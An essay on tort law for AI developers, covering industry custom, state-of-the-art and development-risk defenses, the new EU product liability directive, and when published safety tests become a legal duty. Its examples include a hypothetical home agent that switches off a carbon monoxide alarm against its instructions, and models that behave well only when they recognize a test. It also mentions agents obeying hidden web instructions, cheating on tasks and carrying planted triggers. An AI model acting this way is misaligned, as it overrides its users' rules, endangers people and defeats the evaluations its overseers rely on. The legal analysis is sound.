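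Custom gives weaker support to a developer that follows it. The developer can argue that competitors with similar knowledge also thought the precaution unnecessary, and jurors may hesitate to condemn a whole industry. But the plaintiff can reply that the competitors all wanted to release their models quickly, so their agreement is weak evidence about safety. If no lab had run long-conversation tests, the man in the warfarin case would need an expert to prove that such tests were feasible and worth their cost, but if three labs had run them, the expert could describe what those labs did.

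### Could developers claim the deference that doctors get?

Medical malpractice is the main exception to *Hooper*. Under the traditional rule, professional custom is the standard of care, not just evidence of it. The patient normally needs another doctor to testify that the defendant departed from accepted practice, and jurors can't decide for themselves that accepted practice is too lax. *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a case about a glaucoma test, is a famous exception. Courts' deference to custom has also weakened. In *The Quiet Demise of Deference to Custom* (2000), Philip Peters counted a dozen states that had expressly rejected it.

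AI developers could offer some of the same reasons for deference. Their work is technical, jurors don't understand it, and competent experts disagree about methods, including how to interpret a model's behavior when it recognizes a test. But courts defer to doctors partly because doctors have a common training, need a license, answer to disciplinary boards and owe duties to each patient that are supposed to come before profit. AI developers don't need a license to train a language model. Courts have also been reluctant to treat computing as a profession. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal judge in New Jersey declined to recognize a tort of computer malpractice, saying that technical complexity alone didn't justify one. In that case, though, the customer wanted the special rule, hoping to make the seller liable for more.

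In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi argues that a standard based on professional custom suits essential work where experts can't agree on one right method, and that ordinary software development often fits that description. He thinks AI doesn't fit it yet, partly because society can still manage without AI. He favors strict liability for now, and later a malpractice standard for the parts of the work that still depend on judgment. More than a billion people now use AI, so the claim that society can manage without it is weaker than it was in 2024. The lack of a licensed profession remains a serious obstacle to deferring to custom.

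### What the labs actually test

A lawyer trying to prove the custom among AI labs would have to assemble it from system cards and surveys. The broadest recent survey is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its grades reflect the opinions of a panel of seven experts. The evidence it gathered for them is more useful here. For nine companies' flagship models, it recorded which tests each company had described by June 3, 2026. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Counting its entries gives this picture:

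| Practice reported for the flagship model | Companies (of nine) | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with biological or chemical weapons | 5 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| Hacking tests, as part of a risk assessment | 5 | The same five |
| Tests for deception or other misaligned behavior | 5 | The same five |
| Tests of whether the model could automate AI research | 4 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
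| Tests for manipulating people | 3 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI (through tests of honesty and flattery) |
| Named outside testers before release | 4 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Rewards for finding flaws in the AI, beyond ordinary software bugs | 4 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| New controlled trial of whether the model helps people cause harm | 0 | None |
| Independent review of the company's own safety tests | 0 | None |

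The other four companies are DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in China, and Mistral in France. They published almost nothing in these categories, though Z.ai did report a hacking score as a measure of ability. They may have run tests without publishing them. The Future of Life Institute relied mostly on public documents and couldn't check the companies' claims, but a plaintiff could demand internal records.

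Entries in the same row can also describe very different work. For biological and chemical risks, Anthropic had eleven experts try to get dangerous help from Opus 4.7, and also tested it on long virology tasks and on evading the checks on synthetic DNA orders. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, compared Grok 4.1's scores on sets of questions with those of other models. Both companies tested for biological risk, just as both the *Montrose* and the *Menominee*, one of the tugs that took shelter, had a radio. An expert witness would still have to tell the jury how good each test was.

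Most of the tests in the table concern catastrophes. One of the institute's reviewers called this focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". A table about weapons and hacking would be little help to the man in the warfarin case. He would want to know how many labs test whether a model remembers a user's medicines, and no comparable survey covers that. The closest practice described so far is OpenAI's use of simulated long conversations about mental health and self-harm. It would help him show that testing long conversations was feasible, but it wouldn't prove that labs customarily test for drug interactions.

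### What the labs promise to test

Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The twelve include Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, which the *AI Safety Index* leaves out. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine commit to a timing or frequency for evaluations, and nine state conditions for halting a release. Only seven say they will try to draw out a model's full abilities when they test it.

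Twenty companies had made the underlying pledge, which began at a summit in Seoul in 2024. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), so having one isn't universal even among companies that promised to. The same page points to a brief on the components of a framework by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading labs founded. The Forum also co-funded and coordinated a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories of whether chatbots, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with biological laboratory work, compared with using the internet alone. If competitors can pay for an expensive test together, each will find it harder to argue that the test cost too much.

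A framework is evidence of what a company thought sensible, but custom consists of what companies actually do. Some of the promises are also very modest. xAI's framework allows release only if a model lies less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and few jurors would take meeting that condition as proof of care.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found that a company adopting the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. A plaintiff could use those figures to argue that the industry as a whole had lagged, as Hand said a trade might, in adopting precautions that at least one competitor had already adopted. The developer would reply that the scores measure written policies against the paper's own criteria, and that a company with a weak policy may still test carefully.

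### Outside assessors

Outside testing before release is now close to normal among the leading labs. OpenAI has arranged independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The practice has continued since the *AI Safety Index* stopped collecting evidence. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage. The terms of testing vary widely. No outside group had more than three weeks of continuous access to GPT-5.5, and the outside tests finished only after OpenAI's staff were using the model widely. Meta's outside testers finished before broad use inside the company. Google DeepMind lets testers work without its usual filters, but has the final say over what its model cards report about their findings.

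Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, letting it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR (2026) also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of models automating AI research. This review shows that a lab can submit its own safety argument to outside criticism. It covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it doesn't contradict the zero in the table for newer flagships.

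Some labs are now bringing assessors inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive the kind of access employees have. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few narrow categories, such as customer data. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

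Critics doubt that these assessors are independent enough. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the labs and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Anthropic published the terms a month after Gyges wrote, and their ban on vetoes answers part of the complaint, but METR still can't order Anthropic to do anything.

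Two companies are too few to establish a custom, though under Hand's narrower rule a plaintiff could still ask why the others had no embedded assessors. A developer would have a better answer than the tug owner had, because a radio was cheap and its use was obvious. By contrast, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, which a small developer couldn't match. The plaintiff would also have to show that an assessor would have found the flaw that hurt him, which could be difficult if the assessor was looking for sabotage and might never have asked about warfarin.

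Hiring an assessor does not transfer the duty of care. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it wrote that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, which would make it awkward for the company to blame an evaluator at trial.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some frameworks let a lab do less if its competitors do less. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic has replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, subject to conditions about its competitors. The institute also found that OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated from earlier commitments to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before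 governments have built a lasting replacement.

The details of such clauses matter in court. When OpenAI introduced its version in April 2025, it said it would adjust its requirements only after confirming that the risks had changed, would announce the adjustment publicly, and would keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. Google DeepMind's framework, which METR quotes, covers the security of a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. The framework counts security as adequate, for example, if it matches or exceeds what other models with similar capabilities receive. That makes industry custom part of the company's own policy, but a court following *Hooper* wouldn't have to accept custom as sufficient.

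A reasonable argument supports these clauses where the danger is misuse. If a rival already sells a model that gives the same help with a cyberattack, a developer prevents less harm by withholding its own, because the attacker can use the rival's. In the Hand formula, the expected harm that the precaution would prevent falls while the burden of taking it stays the same. But the argument fails for most injuries to a lab's own users. If a rival stops testing for drug interactions, a person who asks this developer's chatbot about knee pain still needs that testing as much as before.

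A lab that uses such a clause may also create evidence against itself. Its earlier framework shows that it knew about the danger and thought the safeguard necessary, and in its announcement the lab cites competition as the reason for dropping the safeguard. The lab could still prove that the safeguard had turned out to be useless, or that a better one had replaced it.

### Can so few firms form a custom?

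A small industry could meet the test for custom in *Trimarco*. The custom need not be universal, but it must be fairly well defined within the same business, and the defendant must have known of it or been in a position where it should have known. Knowledge is easy to prove because the labs publish system cards and read each other's. Deciding which firms are in the same business is harder. Only five of the nine companies in the table reported tests for biological risk, but those five include every American-owned company, so the custom looks universal if the business is limited to American-owned companies. A startup that adapts another company's model would argue that it is in a different business.

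The practices also change quickly. Anthropic ran controlled trials to test whether Claude Opus 4.6 helped people with dangerous biology, but reported none for Opus 4.7, its next flagship. OpenAI has reported no randomized trial of this kind since GPT-5. A judge could reasonably doubt that a practice is a custom if a company follows it for one model and omits it for the next.

These doubts hurt developers more than plaintiffs. A developer defending an omission as customary needs nearly all of its competitors to have skipped the same precaution, and in a group of nine, one or two careful companies can spoil that defense. A plaintiff doesn't need to show a custom and can point to the one or two companies that took the precaution, as Hand did with the one towing company that supplied radios.

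### Can the labs lower the standard together?

Under *Hooper*, AI labs can't set the legal standard of care through their own common practices, because a jury may find that the whole industry was careless. Labs could set the standard if courts deferred to them as they have traditionally deferred to doctors. That is a strong reason for courts to refuse such deference while a few competing companies make up most of the supposed profession.

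If every lab dropped a test, though, plaintiffs would have less evidence to use against them. A plaintiff could no longer point to a competitor that was still running the test, and would depend more on academics and government testers. He could still use old system cards to prove that the test was once possible and affordable, and the labs would then have to explain why they stopped. They may have a good explanation. Anthropic, for example, says that its newest models pass nearly all of one common type of hacking exercise, so repeating it would reveal little. It would be a much weaker explanation to say that the other labs had stopped too.

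An agreement among labs to stop testing could also break antitrust law. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced smog. The companies settled without a trial and accepted a ban on such agreements. But antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and labs whose frameworks refer to rivals' conduct can relax safeguards without one. One lab can relax a safeguard on its own, a second can cite the first, and a third can cite them both. In a negligence suit against the third, the jury could still ask whether the safeguard's benefits outweighed its burden when the first lab relaxed it.

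## When can a developer say the danger could not have been known?

A developer that gets little help from its competitors' practices may argue instead that the danger was scientifically unknowable when it released the model. In the warfarin case, it would argue that nobody could have known then that a chatbot might lose track of a drug over forty messages. American lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defense, and the European version is the development-risk defense. The argument fits a negligence case, because nobody can take care against an unknowable danger. It is more controversial in products liability, where liability in principle depends on the product and not on how carefully its maker behaved.

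### Three meanings of "state of the art"

In court, "state of the art" can mean what the industry ordinarily does, the safest design that engineers could feasibly have built, or the limit of what science could have discovered. OpenAI calls its testing "state of the art", and the EU's AI Act uses the phrase, so lawyers will keep arguing about what it means.

The developer's defense in the warfarin case depends on which meaning applies. If no other lab tested long conversations, the developer met the industry's usual practice. But it probably fell short of the best feasible design, because hospital software has checked prescriptions against lists of a patient's other drugs for decades, and an engineer could have made the chatbot keep such a list. The developer would also have trouble claiming that science couldn't have discovered the flaw, since anyone with access to the chatbot could have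 held a long conversation with it. If the release came after May 2025, the developer would also have to account for a published warning. That month, Philippe Laban and colleagues reported in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that leading models did much worse when users spread a request over several messages.

Suppose researchers know that some models behave well only when they recognize a test, but nobody knows how to train this out of them. The developer can't claim that researchers were unaware of the danger, but it can still argue that no safer design existed.

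American courts have often confused the different meanings of "state of the art." In a 1979 case about a factory machine, New Jersey's highest court used the phrase for both common practice and the design alternatives that were practical at the time. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) calls the confusion unfortunate and instead uses the test of whether the maker could have adopted a reasonable alternative design.

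Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported cases and found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive. Among other things, courts consider whether the standard reflected what people knew at the time. An AI testing standard written before the first reports of a new failure would therefore give a developer little protection once those reports appear.

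### Asbestos and the duty to find out

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until 1969. By the end of a working day he was blowing asbestos dust out of his nose by the handful. He and his workmates knew the dust was unpleasant but told one another that it dissolved in the lungs. In January 1969 doctors found that he had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. A year later they removed his right lung and diagnosed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. He sued the makers of the insulation for failing to warn him, but died before the trial. The jury set damages at about $79,000.

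In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp.* (1973), the Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict against makers of asbestos insulation, who had argued that they couldn't have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. A case of asbestosis in an English textile worker was identified in 1924, and American reports of cases among insulation workers went back to 1934. One of the makers' own experts agreed that the disease was common knowledge in the 1930s.

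The court's account of a manufacturer's duties matters most for AI. A manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know, keep up with new research, and test its own product, testing more where the danger is greater. It can't just wait for others to report a danger. None of these makers had ever tested how its product affected insulation workers, so not knowing the danger was a poor excuse.

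The makers also relied on a 1945 study of insulation workers in Navy shipyards, in which researchers found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of those workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty years or more to show, so the study had very low sensitivity. A developer has a similar problem if its clean results come from tests that the model can recognize.

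Borel's case also shows that a product can be useful enough to sell and still need a warning. The Fifth Circuit relied on *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), which required the maker of a polio vaccine to warn of a roughly one-in-a-million chance that the vaccine would cause polio, despite the maker's argument that such a small risk couldn't be unreasonable. By the reasoning in *Davis*, a very low failure rate wouldn't excuse an AI developer from warning about a failure that can kill.

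The jury decided that two of the makers were strictly liable for failing to warn, but not negligent for the same failure. The appeals court found this puzzling, since the two tests are nearly the same for warnings, but let it stand. The split result helps explain why plaintiffs plead both negligence and strict liability.

### New Jersey refuses the defense and then retreats

The danger to Borel was foreseeable, so his case didn't settle what should happen when a danger is unforeseeable. New Jersey's highest court faced that question in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), which combined six suits by workers and bereaved families against asbestos companies. The companies said that until the 1960s, American doctors had thought the danger was limited to textile mills, where workers breathed much more dust. The court rejected this defense even though it assumed the claim was true.

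The court reasoned that the companies could insure against injuries and add the cost to their prices, which was fairer than leaving the victims to pay. It also doubted that jurors could work out what scientists might have discovered decades earlier. It defined a hazard as knowable if a scientist could have recognized it using the research and tests available at the time, even if none had. Each side would have to hire historians of science to speculate about whether a scientist could have done so.

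The court's argument most relevant to AI is that the state of the art depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so a company could benefit from the defense because it spent too little. A few labs control access to the internals of the most capable models, and what the public knows about those models depends heavily on what the labs study. The court expected liability to make companies study hazards more, but Ramakrishnan fears it will discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks.

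In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the case of Carol Ann Feldman, whose father, a doctor, gave her the antibiotic Declomycin several times between 1960 and 1963, when she was a small child. Her teeth grew in gray. The court confined its asbestos ruling from two years earlier to the circumstances of that case and held that a drug maker must warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about. "A warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing," the court wrote. But it made the manufacturer prove that it couldn't have known about the danger, because a manufacturer understands its product better than a patient does.

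Lederle, the manufacturer, would have had difficulty proving that. Declomycin is one of the tetracyclines, a family of antibiotics. In 1959 a researcher had reported dark stains on the teeth of 40 out of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses of tetracycline. In November 1962, Lederle proposed a warning for all its tetracyclines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it for the others, but replied that there was practically no clinical evidence about Declomycin itself. Lederle added the warning to Declomycin only in December 1963, after eight doctors had complained. The court found overwhelming evidence that Lederle had known enough to warn by mid-November 1962, and it ordered a new trial.

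A plaintiff could use the same argument against an AI developer. If a developer's earlier models or its competitors' similar models have a dangerous flaw, the lack of direct evidence about its newest model is a weak excuse. The New Jersey Supreme Court also treated complaints from doctors and consumers as a source of knowledge, and said a company that learns of a danger after a sale may have to warn existing customers. A chatbot developer could do this easily, since it can read complaints as they arrive and put a warning on every user's screen.

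### The American rule today

In California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, the state Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991). Carl Anderson, an electrician, said that asbestos at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard had damaged his lungs. The court held that the makers could present evidence that nobody could have known of the danger. Without that defense, it said, strict liability would turn manufacturers into insurers of everyone who used their products.

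The court insisted that this standard was still not negligence. The plaintiff must prove that the best "generally recognized" science of the time revealed or could have revealed the danger, but not that the manufacturer behaved unreasonably. The court said that a manufacturer that reasonably decided not to warn because its own tests contradicted other scientists' findings might escape liability for negligence, but would still be strictly liable for failing to warn of a danger the scientific community knew about. A lab therefore can't ignore a danger that outsiders have established just because its own evaluation found nothing.

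The words "generally recognized" also give developers some protection. A single preliminary experiment, like peralice's two-day test of how Claude Fable 5.2 behaves when told it is in a benchmark, probably wouldn't meet that standard. It could still matter in a negligence case, because a careful developer might be expected to follow it up with a larger test.

Two California Supreme Court justices wrote separately about the limits of the decision. Justice Mosk thought the distinction from negligence made little practical difference, since the plaintiff loses either way if the maker had no means of knowing about the danger. Justice Broussard pointed out that the defense may be irrelevant when a plaintiff argues only that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The man in the warfarin case could make that argument, because most people expect a chatbot to remember what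 they have just told it, and this expectation doesn't depend on what researchers knew.

Anderson's attorney told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that an unforeseen loss should fall on the manufacturer, which had made the product and profited from it. An attorney for Fibreboard, one of the manufacturers, said that a ruling for Anderson would have led companies to issue excessive warnings of little benefit to consumers. Chatbots already carry notices that they can make mistakes, but these do very little to help someone taking warfarin.

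Most states now require some form of foreseeability, though Hawaii's courts rejected that requirement in the 1980s. The *Restatement (Third)* limits design and warning claims to foreseeable risks and generally requires the plaintiff to prove that a risk was foreseeable. But it assumes that a seller knows whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. Massachusetts once followed New Jersey's strict approach, but in 1998 its highest court adopted a rule much like the *Restatement*'s.

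Some state legislatures have written the defense into statutes, with different meanings. Under New Jersey's statute, with some exceptions, a manufacturer isn't liable for a defective design if no practical and technically feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. Under model jury instructions from the New Jersey Courts, the manufacturer must plead this as an affirmative defense. Under a related instruction from the same courts, proving the defense ends the case, but if an alternative was feasible, the jury must still decide whether it was reasonable.

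Missouri's statute gives a complete defense to strict liability for failure to warn if the maker proves that the danger was unknown and that nobody could reasonably have discovered it. A developer whose model had a known flaw that nobody could fix could therefore have a good defense to a design claim in New Jersey and none to a failure-to-warn claim in Missouri. Indiana presumes that a product isn't defective if it conformed to the "generally recognized state of the art", which leaves judges to decide what the phrase means.

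### The European development-risk defense

The European rule came out of the thalidomide scandal, in which a drug for morning sickness caused severe birth defects. In 1985 the European Community adopted Directive 85/374, which makes producers liable without proof of fault for products that don't provide the safety a person is entitled to expect. Under Article 7(e), a producer is not liable if it proves that the "state of scientific and technical knowledge" when it put the product into circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states could leave this defense out of their national laws, and Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products.

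The United Kingdom's version, in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, looked softer because it asks whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission took the country to the European Court of Justice, arguing that this wording would let companies rely on their industry's usual precautions. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), extracted in Legal Guide's *Product Liability II*, the court dismissed the complaint because it saw no sign that British judges would interpret the Act differently from the directive.

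The court interpreted the directive itself strictly. A producer must measure itself against the most advanced knowledge in any field, provided that knowledge was accessible when it put the product into circulation, regardless of the industry's usual practice or what the producer actually knew.

Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, illustrated inaccessible knowledge with research that an academic in Manchuria publishes in Chinese in a local journal that doesn't circulate outside the region. That example is little help to AI developers today, because researchers worldwide post their papers online, China has some of the strongest AI labs, and a language model can translate a paper in seconds. Tesauro also thought that one isolated warning could make a risk foreseeable, even if most experts disagreed with it. That is a much lower threshold than California's requirement of general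 recognition.

The defense helps little when a simple test would have revealed the danger. In the British case *Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000), a twelve-year-old boy was attaching a sleeping bag to a pushchair in 1990 when an elastic strap sprang back and its metal buckle injured his eye. The Court of Appeal found that Mothercare had not been negligent, because manufacturers at the time couldn't reasonably have been expected to recognize the hazard. But Mothercare was still strictly liable, and Article 7(e) didn't protect it, because anyone could have discovered the problem by stretching the strap. The warfarin developer would be in much the same position.

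### Infected blood

The harder cases involve a type of defect that everyone in the field knows about but no test can find in a particular item. The leading example is *A and others v National Blood Authority and another*, decided by the Queen's Bench Division in 2001. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products in England and Wales from March 1988 onward. Doctors already knew that some transfusions caused a form of hepatitis that was neither type A nor type B, but at first they could not test donations for the virus.

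The blood authorities argued that patients could expect reasonable precautions but not perfectly clean blood. Justice Burton disagreed. He held that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood, because nobody had warned patients of the risk, and the doctors' own knowledge of it didn't count. He also held that whether the authorities could have avoided the infection, and at what cost, was irrelevant to whether the blood was defective.

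Burton then rejected the defense under Article 7(e). He held that once accessible information reveals a type of defect, a producer can't escape liability by showing that it had no way to tell which items were affected. The defense could cover an occasional bad item only while nobody knew about the underlying problem.

An Amsterdam court had reached the opposite result in 1999, in *Scholten v Foundation Sanquin*. A patient had caught HIV from donated blood. The donor had been infected so recently that the available test couldn't detect the virus. The court agreed that the blood was defective but accepted the development-risk defense, because the blood bank had no practical way to find the virus in that donation.

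The two courts disagreed about what a producer has to be able to discover. Burton thought it was the general problem of infected blood, and the Amsterdam court thought it was the infection in that particular donation. The Dutch interpretation is closer to the ordinary meaning of Article 7(e), since knowing that some bags are infected doesn't reveal which ones. Burton's interpretation fits the purpose of the directive better. Under the Dutch interpretation, a producer could keep supplying a product with a known danger, say nothing about it, and leave the loss with whoever received a bad item. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a view like Burton's in 1995, in a case about an exploding mineral-water bottle with an undetected crack.

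Neither blood ruling binds courts across Europe. The British government decided not to appeal Burton's ruling, although it saw that an appeal could have clarified the future liability of health service bodies (Hansard, 2001). In later cases about hip implants, English judges disagreed with Burton's view that avoidability is irrelevant to whether a product is defective. In the Queen's Bench Division judgment, Burton also found, as a fallback, that the authorities could have discovered the infection in individual donations by March 1990, so the defense would have failed against patients infected after that date even under the Dutch interpretation.

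### A known AI failure that no test can find

Suppose a family lets an AI agent manage the devices in its home. The father tells it to stop the constant notifications, and it switches off the carbon monoxide alarm, although its instructions forbid it to touch safety equipment. The boiler then leaks carbon monoxide, and two people are hospitalized. Before release, the agent had obeyed such prohibitions in thousands of tests. Published research had already shown that some models recognize tests and behave better in them, but no evaluation could reliably establish whether this one did.

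The analogy with blood is imperfect because only a few donations were infected, whereas every copy of a model is the same. Burton treated an infected bag as a "non-standard" item that differed from what the producer meant to supply, and a flaw in every copy of a model doesn't fit that description well. His rule about known defects should still apply, because it rests on the unfairness of supplying a product with a known danger and leaving the injured to bear the loss. With AI, the uncertainty is about which models have the flaw and which of a flawed model's millions of actions will show it.

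The developer's chances would depend on the rule that the court applied:

| Rule | What the court would ask | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Industry custom, in a negligence case | Did other labs have a better test or safeguard? | Helps the developer if none did, but isn't conclusive |
| New Jersey's design statute | Was a safer design feasible without spoiling the product? | The developer wins only if it wasn't |
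| California's rule on warnings | Was the danger generally recognized? | The developer probably loses if it gave no adequate warning |
| Burton's interpretation of Article 7(e) | Did anyone know about this type of defect? | The developer loses the defense |
| The Amsterdam court's interpretation | Could anyone have found the defect in this model? | The developer might succeed |

Even in New Jersey, showing that nobody could detect the flaw would not be enough, because the developer could have guarded against the flaw without detecting it. Ordinary software outside the model could have blocked every command to switch off an alarm. Doctors had no comparable way to make an infected blood donation harmless, so AI developers will often have a weaker excuse than the blood authorities did.

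### The new European directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. People can claim for physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and the loss of data they don't use professionally.

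The preamble says that information is not a product, so a chatbot developer could argue that its chatbot's advice is not one either. In 2021, under the old directive, the Court of Justice refused to treat a newspaper as a defective product after it told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The two sides in the warfarin case would therefore have much the same dispute as in the United States, over whether the fault lay in the advice or in the software.

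The new directive keeps the development-risk defense but extends the period that counts. The developer must prove that objective scientific and technical knowledge would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect when it placed the product on the market or while the product was within its control. Lawyers may argue about the "or", but the preamble supports the longer period by referring to the period of control and to the most advanced accessible knowledge. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers still controls it when an injury occurs. If a paper describes a flaw in March and the flaw hurts someone in June, the company will struggle to rely on what researchers knew when the chatbot launched the previous autumn. Control also includes the ability to send updates, so the same problem can arise with a model that runs on a customer's own device.

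The directive also makes it easier to obtain and prove the facts. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. This is a large change for countries where parties have had little access to each other's files. Disclosure could also undermine the defense, because the files might show that the developer's own staff had found the danger it calls undiscoverable.

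A court must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the injury, the court presumes whichever of these the claimant shows to be likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

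Countries that already exclude the development-risk defense may continue to do so, and any member state may exclude it for particular categories of product if it can justify this in the public interest. Where the defense survives, the new wording doesn't settle the disagreement between Burton and the Amsterdam court. It still refers to discovering that the product is defective, without specifying whether knowledge of the general type of defect is enough to defeat the defense. The United Kingdom has left the EU and keeps its 1987 Act, so Burton's judgment will remain relevant there.

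### What could still be unknowable

By late 2026, researchers and developers have described many of the failures a plaintiff might allege. Models invent facts, flatter users in ways that can feed delusions, and help with cyberattacks. Agents follow malicious instructions hidden in web pages, cheat on tasks, and sometimes break rules to finish a job. Developers report several of these problems in their own system cards. A developer would find it very hard to call any of them unknowable, even if it couldn't tell how badly its newest model was affected. It would do better to argue that it gave an adequate warning, that no reasonable design would have prevented the injury, or, in a court that followed the Amsterdam ruling, that nobody could have found the flaw in that model.

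It is less clear how specific a published warning has to be. A developer could not learn about a problem with carbon monoxide alarms from the widely read warning that advanced AI could be dangerous, just as Lederle could not learn about the harm to children's teeth from the statement that drugs have side effects. By contrast, the doctors in the blood case knew about a particular disease and how patients caught it. A sensible standard would be whether a competent developer could have used the warning to choose a test or a precaution. A report that agents override safety instructions to finish a task would meet that standard, unlike a general prediction of catastrophe.

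A danger was knowable if tests available at the time would have revealed it, even if no one had published a warning. The defense is therefore hard to use when a flaw appears in a model's ordinary answers, because anyone with access can ask questions and read the replies. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure computer code could make it express hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. The result surprised many researchers, but a developer that had trained a model this way could have noticed the change by asking it some ordinary questions. An American court might excuse a developer that had no reason to ask them, since the *Restatement* requires only reasonable testing. The European standard is stricter because it depends on what science could have discovered, not on what a reasonable company would have looked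 for.

The defense is strongest for failures that nobody has described and that no existing method could reveal. One might be so rare that no feasible number of tests would produce it. Another might arise only when a model interacts with a system that someone else builds years later. A flaw might also leave no trace in a model's answers until an unusual event triggers it. But researchers have already built models with hidden triggers, so under Burton's interpretation that type of defect is known. Even a danger that could not have been known would excuse a developer only briefly. After the first injury became public, other developers would have to take it into account, and under the new directive so would the original developer if it still controlled the model.

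## When does a published test become one that a developer must run?

A developer can learn about a danger from a published warning without learning which test the law requires. Courts have no procedure for turning a research paper into a legal duty. In practice, skipping a test becomes harder to defend as researchers publish it, other teams confirm that it works, someone releases tools that make it affordable, and competitors adopt it. Eventually an expert can tell a jury that a careful developer would have run it.

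### From a paper to a duty

In the warfarin case, the injured man's expert would probably start with *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, a May 2025 paper by Laban and colleagues. They took instructions that models followed well in a single message, split them into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39%.

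The paper gave developers notice, and under *Borel* a company's failure to read it is no defense. But the paper's tasks, such as writing code and summarizing documents, did not concern medicines. The expert would have to explain why a competent developer should have seen the connection to drug interactions.

Replication matters because one team's result may depend on which models it chose or how its simulated user behaved. Other teams need to confirm that the failure is real and that the test detects it accurately, since the test might miss most of the models that forget a user's medicines, or flag many that don't. As long as nobody knows how accurate the test is, a developer has a reasonable excuse for not spending much on it.

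Publicly released tools weaken the excuse that a test is too burdensome to run. In February 2024 Microsoft released PyRIT, free software that automates attacks on a model using one or more messages. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, in which one AI system holds long conversations with the model under test and another scores the transcripts. A developer that once needed its own engineers to simulate forty-message conversations can now adapt existing software. This lowers the burden in the Hand formula, so skipping the test can become negligent even though the danger is the same.

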